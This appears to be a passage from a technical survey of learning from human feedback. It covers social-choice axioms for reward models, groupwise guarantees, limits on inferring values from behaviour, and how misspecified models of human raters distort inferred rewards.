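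Unanimity is a weaker demand, requiring only that A rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. Every standard voting rule meets it, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit if each answer can have any reward. But a real reward model computes rewards from features of the answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate unanimity.

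*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as the voters, as when an AI judge compares answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In a small example adapted from a construction in that paper, helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
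| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Bold | 1 | −1.5 | 0.46 |
| Reckless | 5 | −5.9 | 0.86 |

The best-fitting weights are about −0.9 on helpfulness and −0.9 on harmlessness, so the reward model penalises both qualities it was supposed to encourage. This happens because the weights are chosen to match the size of each majority as closely as possible. Two-thirds majorities imply moderate reward gaps between the plain, bold and reckless answers, and with only two weights to adjust, the fit is closest when both are negative. The one unanimous vote, for the slightly better answer over the plain one, has almost no influence because the two answers' features differ so little.

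Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure to respect unanimity persists even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of fixed width, so a larger model doesn't necessarily fix it. They also showed that weighted sums do respect unanimity if the data is changed so that the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. Ge and colleagues instead designed a new rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimity and follows the majority on every pair whenever some weighted sum can do so. The rule doesn't work by minimising a loss, so it is harder to fit into existing training.

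None of this shows how often deployed reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Hundreds of raters are hardly ever unanimous, but when answers are judged on a handful of principles, one answer is often better on all of them. Giving the worse answer a higher reward would then clearly be a defect.

### Guarantees for every group

All the methods so far give everyone the same policy. Chatbots with user accounts often know something about the person asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) uses this information to extend the best possible guarantee from the whole population to each group within it.

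If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning once for each. But a user may be a student, a parent and a Spanish speaker at the same time, and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of 20 groups could mean a million policies, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps one set of odds per group, blends those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups need more.

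The worst-case factor in the table above also applies to each group, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

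In the 60–40 example, a chatbot that knew each user's group could give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average utility of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the best shared answer. But the developer has to define the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use. If group membership is unrelated to users' preferences, the earlier limit applies again. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

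### One shared reward and the choice of goal

People often agree, which is the simplest defence of a single reward. Most users want code that runs and summaries that leave out nothing important, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard fit ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from raters who read the question differently. A single reward also needs no records of which rater made which choice, and a developer can inspect it more easily than a game between policies.

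One merit of the Borda count is that it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics call the results bland. But a rule that gave full weight to how strongly people feel would give the most power to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

That is one reason to doubt that average utility is the right standard. Aouad and colleagues defend the standard by citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi and the standard's long use in economics. However, averaging requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and comparisons don't supply one. Comparisons remove differences in how harshly people rate, but each person's utilities may still be in different units. In the Bradley–Terry model, a minority that favours B by 4 chooses B 98% of the time. They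 may care twice as much as the majority, or they may care no more than anyone else and read more carefully. If the developer decides that everyone's gap between A and B should count equally, A wins by 0.2, and the majority's choice was right.

Even with a common scale, maximizing average utility is only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer can't pursue that goal with one comparison per person, since an even vote could come from users who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong and opposite views.

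## Can a person's values be recovered from what they do?

Even with unlimited data and the right feedback model, an observer can't always recover a person's values from their behaviour, because very different values can lead to the same behaviour. The same problem arises with groups, since very different populations can produce the same votes. It is much worse when the observer doesn't know how well people turn their values into actions.

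### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

If we assume that a person always acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything they do. If we instead assume that their choices are noisy, as in the Boltzmann model, a reward of zero would make them act at random, so a steady habit shows that they care about something.

Other changes to the reward are harder to detect. One is a change of scale, which is harmless because the scale is only a convention. A more troublesome one is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

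$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose someone can walk straight home, for a reward of 1, or go through a park. Walking to the park has a reward of 0, and walking home from there has a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the park route is worth 0.9, so going straight home is better. Now suppose the park has a potential of 10 and the other places have a potential of zero.

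| | Walking to the park | From the park to home | Park route, γ = 0.9 | Park route, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | −9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Someone with the shaped reward loves arriving at the park and hates leaving it, but at a discount factor of 0.9 they behave exactly like someone with the original reward. In general, the added terms cancel along any path, apart from the potential of the starting state. The values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, which doesn't change behaviour in the standard models because they depend only on the differences between those values. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a task that never ends is a special case, in which every state has the same potential.

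For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the log-probability of each action is a reward that explains the person's behaviour perfectly. It is also a shaped version of their true reward. Rawat and Rust give the formula, in which the potential is the person's own value function. A program that has only copied someone's behaviour has therefore found a valid reward, but one that mixes the true reward with the future reward the person expects.

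When an action can lead to several outcomes by chance, a person's behaviour reveals only the average reward over those outcomes, not the reward for each one. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right ends straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards and moves straight up or down have none, the two functions produce identical behaviour on this grid. If the grid were not slippery and every step went straight, a person with the first function would go right and a person with the second would go left.

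### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate proved exactly how much each standard model leaves open, assuming that the model is correct and the observer knows its parameters.

| Assumed behaviour | Changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal | What all the remaining rewards agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | the best policies |
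| Boltzmann | potential shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes | the ranking of all policies |
| Maximum-entropy | the same as for Boltzmann | the ranking of all policies |

The first row also requires the demonstrator to take each optimal action at least some of the time, so that the observer can see which actions are equally good. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about situations that never arise.

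The last column applies only to the environment in which the observer watched the person. In that environment, the ambiguity is harmless under the noisy models, because every reward that fits the person's behaviour has the same best policies as the true reward and ranks imperfect policies in the same order. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, since watching someone always walk straight home doesn't show whether they find the park slightly worse or dreadful. That difference matters if the machine trained on the reward sometimes takes wrong turns.

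The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In the table for the walk home, lowering the discount factor to 0.8 makes the park route better under the shaped reward, but not under the original. With a potential of 100, lowering it to 0.89 is enough. Changing the probabilities of what follows each action causes a similar problem, as in the dry floor example. Skalse and Abate proved that after any such change, even in a single state, the old behaviour is consistent with rewards that rank the policies in almost opposite orders. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

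These are worst cases, and a little knowledge can rule them out. If the observer knows that walking straight home is worth 1 and that each part of the park route is worth between −1 and 1, the park's potential can't exceed 1.1. Going straight home is then still the better choice at a discount factor of 0.8. Economists add such knowledge by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. In a problem with 100 states and three actions, this leaves 200 rewards to find, and behaviour provides 200 independent choice probabilities to find them from. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about a changed environment may be wrong.

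Some predictions hold whichever reward the observer picks. If the council pays walkers a bonus worth 0.5 for going to the park, the park route is worth 1.4 under both reward functions. But if the council doubles the reward for the walk home from the park, the route is worth 1.8 under the original reward and −7.2 under the shaped one, because the shaped reward for that walk was negative. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies important classes of predictions that don't depend on which reward is picked.

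Another remedy is to observe the person in a different environment. Seeing them once on a dry floor would show which of the two grid rewards is right. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know which model of behaviour is right. They generously assume that the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. They then split the policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a function that takes in a reward and gives back a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill,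 biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. (Xing's result that unknown attention and defaults can fit any reward to a set of votes has the same form.)

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate explanations:

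- The indifferent planner acts out $\pi$ regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

A choice between two desserts is simple enough that we can list every possibility. Suppose someone eats cake every evening, when an apple is always available too. Ignoring ties, either the cake or the apple is better for them, and there are four possible planners.

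| Planner | Choice if cake is better | Choice if the apple is better |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | cake | apple |
| Picks the worse option | apple | cake |
| Always picks cake | cake | cake |
| Always picks the apple | apple | apple |

Eating cake fits four of the eight combinations, two in each column. If all eight were equally likely at the start, the observer should still give even odds that cake is better, and watching more evenings will not change those odds.

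The usual model of raters has the same problem. Boltzmann probabilities depend on $e^{\beta r}$, which stays the same if both β and the reward $r$ change sign. Developers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they can't confirm this from the clicks alone.

This ignorance can be costly. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an assistant has to choose the person's dessert. The worst possible mistake costs 2. An assistant that always serves cake risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin risks an average loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one:

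$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi_A,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, and $\text{Reg}(\pi_A,R)$ is how much reward it gives up compared with the best policy for $R$.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

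A short program can turn the simplest compatible explanation into the person's policy by running its planner on its reward. Another short program can turn that policy into any of the three degenerate explanations, so each of these is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

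This argument relies heavily on the word "slightly." How much longer one explanation is than another depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in contrived languages. Small differences can also matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. So if the true explanation were also the shortest, we might still find it by preferring simpler explanations.

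Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behavior is not the shortest. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Every explanation has to reproduce those prices, but the true one must also specify how much of each price was a mistake, which takes extra information. This seems right, and it makes simplicity a poor guide to values even if the formal result doesn't completely rule it out. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

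The same problem appeared in the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, where the network that predicted new moves best was nearly useless for inferring rewards.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the task needs normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and observation cannot supply them. In the dessert example, suppose the observer starts out 70% sure that the person picks the better option and gives each of the other planners a 10% probability. After the observer sees the person eat cake, their confidence that cake is better rises from 50% to 80%, entirely because of the assumption about the planner.

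Assuming only that people are good at getting what they want is not enough to recover their values. This assumption counts against the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but it fits the greedy explanation perfectly, because that explanation implies that the person has never made a mistake. An AI that accepted the greedy explanation would give more cake to someone who eats it every evening and regrets it. A useful assumption has to be more specific, for example that people are more likely to make mistakes when they are tired or when the temptation is in front of them.

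Watching the person in more environments helps with potential shaping but not here, because the policy already covers every situation and the greedy and anti-greedy explanations match it in all of them. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. An observer who has seen both situations still can't tell whether the agent wanted to press the first button and the switch overrode that, wanted to press the second and the switch allowed it to, or wanted to follow the switch. Advertising creates the same ambiguity. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a program that assumes they are rational will infer that they like the product.

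Observing behavior in more environments does help once the observer has narrowed down the possible planners. The detour around the doughnut shop in the work of Evans and colleagues is informative because they consider only a few kinds of planner, one of which avoids temptation.

Combining different kinds of feedback has a similar limit. Suppose a person's choices and stated preferences each identify the better of two options 80% of the time, with independent errors. They then agree 68% of the time, and when they do, an observer who initially thought either option equally likely to be better can be 94% sure that they are right. But if each were right only 20% of the time, they would also agree 68% of the time, and when they did, the observer should be 94% sure that they are wrong. The rate of agreement can therefore show how reliable the sources are only if the observer assumes that they are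 right more often than not. Most people would grant that mild assumption. The independence of the errors is more doubtful, since someone who eats too much cake may also have convinced themselves that it is good for them.

An observer could ask people which of their actions were mistakes. A smoker can say they want to quit, which their purchases don't show. The observer still has to decide how far to trust such reports. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that the order of the questions can change how they describe their values. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a famous puzzle involving gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Self-reports can correct particular errors, but a program that relies on them needs a model of how people answer questions about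 themselves.

The observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls, matching his bet, but the call alone doesn't show what she wants. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confident manner that he would probably win, she wants to flatter him by losing. If Alice is human, it is hard to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

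Perhaps the best practical reply is that people infer what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A developer could try to give a program the same assumptions, for instance by training it on people's judgements about which actions were mistakes. The theorems don't rule this out, and it may well be enough for a task like choosing desserts.

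But human-like assumptions do not always settle what someone prefers, even when humans apply them. The people who watched the character in the doughnut experiment split almost evenly over what it preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A program that copies human assumptions has to copy those of particular people, and even wide agreement on an assumption would not show that it is true.

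### The same argument in economics

Economists have long argued about a version of this question. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to a 1948 paper by Paul Samuelson, someone who buys tea when they could have had coffee has shown that they prefer tea. The theory requires no access to the person's mind, only that their choices be consistent, so they can't pick coffee the next time both are available at the same prices. If all their choices are consistent in this way, some ranking of the options describes those choices.

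If a ranking of options explains a person's choices, the opposite ranking explains them equally well, provided the person always picks the worse option. Economists who use the first ranking to measure welfare, or how well off the person is, are therefore assuming a planner (a rule for how preferences lead to choices) that picks the better option. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption an often acceptable approximation, but object that people who miss a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

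The assumption matters less for forecasts than for claims about welfare. Suppose an efficient car costs \$1,500 more than an ordinary one and saves \$2,000 in fuel, but buyers notice only half of the saving and so turn it down. An economist who assumes that they noticed all of it will infer that they would give up at least \$500 to avoid the efficient car. The model correctly predicts that they will keep buying the ordinary car at current prices. It also implies that persuading them to switch would not make them better off, when they would gain \$500. The Danish study of car taxes includes both forecasts and welfare claims, and its finding that most citizens would benefit depends on the stronger assumption.

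Defenders of revealed preference can fairly ask who decides that a choice is a mistake. Perhaps the buyers just think the efficient car is ugly, and an official who overrules them is imposing a different taste. Behavioural economists answer with cases of contradictory choices. Suppose an employee stays in a pension plan if the company enrols them automatically, but never joins if they have to fill in a form. The two choices reveal opposite preferences about the same plan. An economist can refuse to rank the two options, or can decide that one setting counts for more, perhaps because it gives people time to think. The second approach relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

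An economist who is unsure about welfare can still publish the forecast and leave questions of welfare to voters, but a developer who trains an assistant on the recovered reward can't leave those questions open, because the assistant will treat that reward as the person's welfare every time it acts.

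## How much harm does a wrong model of the person do?

A developer has to choose a feedback model, and every available model is wrong about people in some way. This would matter little if a slightly wrong model always produced only a slightly wrong reward. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove whether it does, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### A tiny error that ruins the estimate

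*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the reward by one or more numbers $\theta$, such as how much reaching a goal is worth. It measures the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true $\theta^*$ and the learned $\hat\theta$, and the error in the model of the person by the divergence $D_{KL}$ between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act. For example, the careless goldfish raters choose poem A 75% of the time, while Bradley–Terry with the true gap of 1.47 predicts 81%, so the divergence is 0.012.

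Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong model of the person can lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

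In an example adapted from theirs, a person sets a dimmer anywhere between dark and bright, and a program tries to infer which they like. This person likes the dark, but they also like a few settings at the very top of the range, a band so narrow that they choose it less than once in a thousand tries. A model that leaves out this quirk predicts their choices almost perfectly. But if the only recorded setting falls in that band, a program using the model infers that they love bright light.

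The theorem requires the recorded actions to be the person's most likely ones. The sliver meets this requirement because each setting inside it is more likely than any single setting outside, even though the sliver as a whole hardly ever comes up. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unrealistic for this reason, and because the quirk has to be exactly where the data are.

### One hill or two

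Their second theorem is the good news. If behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward, then on average over datasets

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{person}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}})\big]$$

where the right-hand side averages over the situations the person actually meets. Halving the model's divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

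Log-concavity requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, to have no more than one peak, so an action that has started to become less likely as $\theta$ rises can't become more likely again later. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Strong log-concavity also requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$.

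With unlimited data, only the assumed model needs the property. The program chooses the $\theta$ that maximizes the model's average log-probability. At the true $\theta^*$, this average is below its maximum by at most the divergence $D$. If the curve of the average against $\theta$ bends downwards at a rate of at least $c$, then $\theta^*$ is at most $\sqrt{2D/c}$ from the chosen $\theta$.

For Bradley–Terry, the bend at a given gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing the better answer. It is 0.25 for equal answers, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. If the developer knows that no gap exceeds 2, the upper bound on the error for the careless raters is 0.48, and the actual error is 0.37. If gaps can reach 4, the bound rises to 1.16. The guarantee is weakest when some answers are so much better than others that nearly everyone agrees, because the curve is almost flat there.

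Log-concavity can fail in ordinary problems too. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of that move, plotted against $\theta$, therefore has two peaks, and a small error in the model of the person could shift the estimate of $\theta$ from one peak to the other.

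They also work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the person discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the model by $\hat\gamma$, with $|A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\hat\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

This limit shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does. But with five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem is a reason to improve models of people, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is good enough.

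### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

The experiments are more reassuring than the constants. In every test, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally. In three gridworlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer one worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted, while the program assumed noisy but unbiased planning. In Lunar Lander, a video game, the program had to infer where the landing pad was from 10,000 observed moves. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines pushed, and others had not finished learning to fly.

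Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modeled them as experts would infer the wrong location for the pad. When the researchers changed the program's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate.

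This is encouraging, but the test was easy. In every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The experiments also moved from the wrong model to the right one by simply mixing the two, and real psychological models don't improve that way. A model might get better at predicting people in general while getting worse at predicting them in the few moments that reveal what they want, as happened with the model of pedagogic demonstrators.

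### A stricter test

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses a stricter standard. It calls a model robust to an error if every reward the model could infer from the person's behaviour has exactly the same best policies as the true reward or, in a stronger version, ranks all policies in the same order. The paper assumes unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
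|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | some, with no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

The optimal model fails because it assumes that a person takes all of the best actions and no others, so any deviation changes which actions it identifies as best. The Boltzmann model can get some rewards wrong and still identify the best action. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a person chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. With β = 1, the inferred reward of the third answer is 0.41 higher than that of the second, when it should be 1 lower. The first answer still ranks highest, so the error does no harm as long as that answer is available.

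None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what follows each action. In the walk home example, suppose going straight home is worth 1, walking to the park 0, and taking the muddy path from the park to home −1. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so the park route is worth −0.9 to them. A program that assumes 0.8 could infer a reward of −80 for walking to the park and 98.875 for the path home. With a factor of 0.8, these also add up to −0.9, so the program reproduces the person's choices exactly. But a machine that uses these rewards to plan with the correct factor of 0.9 values the park route at 8.99, so it sends people along the muddy path instead of straight home.

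Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what the 2023 paper presumed. To compare two rewards, they remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, scale each reward to length 1, and take half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the learned reward and the true one.

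Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as bad. Someone whose reward for A exceeds that for B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite reward chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can confuse the two. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because most of a reward's size can lie in a potential.

### Why both results can be true

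The two groups measure error differently. In the last example, the rewards differ by 0.02, so their squared distance is 0.0004, which Hong and colleagues would count as a negligible error. Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error, because a machine trained on the wrong reward would always pick the worse option. They also object to squared distance because doubling a reward can produce a large distance without changing any decision. Their own measure can overstate the harm, though. Reversing the order of A and B does little harm if the person barely cares about the difference, but it does real harm if the gap is small only because the person chooses carelessly.

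They also allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one $\theta^*$ and that rewards stay within fixed limits, which excludes the −80 and 98.875 in the park. In the park example, the damage is roughly the error in the discount factor times the size of the potential. An error of 0.001 could do as much harm as the error of 0.1, but only if the rewards were about a hundred times larger. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't rule out the true reward.

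In practice, then, the harm depends on how much the developer already knows about the reward. A program that has to find one landing pad is close to the conditions of the optimistic theorem. A neural network that could represent almost any reward is closer to the conditions of the pessimistic theorem, especially if it learns from demonstrations or long agent tasks. This particular danger doesn't arise with comparisons between single chatbot answers when the model treats each answer as one complete action, because such a model has no discount factor or dynamics to get wrong.

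### Biases that reveal more than perfect planning

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of bias in human planning, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over chance. In 20 small random environments, a program used up to 30 of the simulated person's moves to calculate the probability of each of 64 possible rewards. When the program had an exact model of the bias, every kind except loss aversion could reveal more about the reward than perfect planning did. Optimism at the right strength was the most informative.

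In their driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merges between two cars whatever speed they prefer, so watching them shows nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver merges if they don't mind going slowly, but tries to overtake and ends up off the road if they want to go fast, so their behavior reveals their preference.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Match between learned and true reward | Share of the best possible return |
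|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 86% |

There were four possible rewards, so the 25% in the last row is no better than guessing. The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single reward instead of a probability for each of the four. Its estimate from the far-sighted driver barely resembled the true reward, but driving by it earned 86% of the best return.

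Assuming the wrong kind of person was much more harmful. When the program treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, it could do worse than if it had never watched them. Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1, and the program assigns equal probability to a distant one being worth 4 or 1. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead takes the nearby prize either way, so the choice carries no information about the distant prize's value. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 still lowers the probability that the distant prize is worth 4 from 50% to 9%, and to under 1% after a second such choice.

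Modeling a short-sighted person as short-sighted often worked better than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the program was not given the degree of short-sightedness or used a different formula for it from the true one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planning formula often did well without modelling biases. This is partly because Shah and colleagues scored how well a machine could plan with the inferred reward, while Chan and colleagues mainly scored how much probability the program gave to the true reward. A program can be confidently wrong about how much better one prize is than another and still walk to the right square. Chan and colleagues' score matters more if the machine will face trade-offs that the person never demonstrated.

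### Options the person never had

Freedman and colleagues studied programs that are wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate summarise the study as finding that this error is catastrophic in some cases.

Suppose someone drinks tea every morning because they believe the coffee has run out, but the program's model lists both as available. The program starts with equal odds that they prefer coffee by 2 or prefer tea by 2. After one cup of tea, the probability that they prefer coffee falls to 12%. After three cups it falls to 0.2%, and it keeps falling with each further cup. If the model had listed only tea, the probability would have stayed at 50%, because a choice with no alternative reveals nothing about preference.

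Leaving an option off the list is safer, as long as independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. A program that ignores coffee learns nothing about coffee but can still compare tea and juice correctly. Independence fails for near-duplicates like the red and blue buses, so leaving one out can distort the remaining comparisons.

### The wrong curve from reward to choice

The link function converts the difference in reward between two options into the probability that a person chooses the better one. The choice between Bradley–Terry's logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve hardly matters for pairwise comparisons, but people could follow a very different curve. For example, they might barely notice small differences in reward and react strongly once a difference is large enough.

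Kallus simulated raters of this kind. Under his most distorted curve, 56% of raters choose the better answer when the gap between two answers is 1, and 94% do when it is 2. Bradley–Terry would estimate these gaps as 0.24 and 2.76, making the second look more than eleven times as large as the first when it is really twice as large. With 1,000 comparisons of ten possible answers, direct preference optimisation found good policies when the true curve was logistic, and its policies got worse as the curve moved further from logistic.

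His remedy, proposed in December 2025, adapts direct preference optimisation so that it does not assume a particular curve. One version estimates the curve from the votes during training, in a way that limits small errors in the curve to a second-order effect on the policy. Another fits no curve and only tries to rank pairs correctly by how likely the first answer is to win.

The curve and the rewards can be learned from the same votes because the gaps between rewards have to add up. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the answers are varied enough, only one curve makes all the sums work, apart from its scale, and the scale does not matter because there is a limit on how far the policy may drift. Learning the curve does not protect against uneven attention, since the same curve applies to every pair.

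### Accurate probabilities that training spoiled

Training on comparisons can even damage a model that was initially accurate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past a fragile object. The model gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, and its estimates of the danger on layouts it had never seen were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons from a simulated judge, which truthfully picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. After Bradley–Terry training on these comparisons, the model gave 33 to 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in that situation.

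The cause is a wrong model of the judge. The training treats a win as a sign that an outcome is probable, but an outcome can win merely by being closer to what happened. Suppose a cube stops short of its target half the time and overshoots it half the time. "On target" beats "short" whenever the cube overshoots, and beats "overshoots" whenever it stops short. All three outcomes win half their comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives each a probability of one third, although the true probability of "on target" is zero.

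More feedback can't fix the error caused by a wrong model of the person. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that the ideal Bradley–Terry solution would misplace 37.9% of the probability, and the trained models came close to that figure. Training on the same comparisons with a loss function based on the judge's actual rule reduced the misplaced probability to less than 1%.

How much harm the error did depended on where the misplaced probability went. Some of it went to physically impossible accidents, which made the robot too cautious. With the old safety threshold, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Adjusting the threshold removed the loss, but doing so requires the data on true outcomes that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers removed the impossible outcomes from the list, about 29 percentage points of misplaced probability remained,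 but the average loss from using the old threshold became too small to establish. The model's most likely outcome was still correct almost as often as before.

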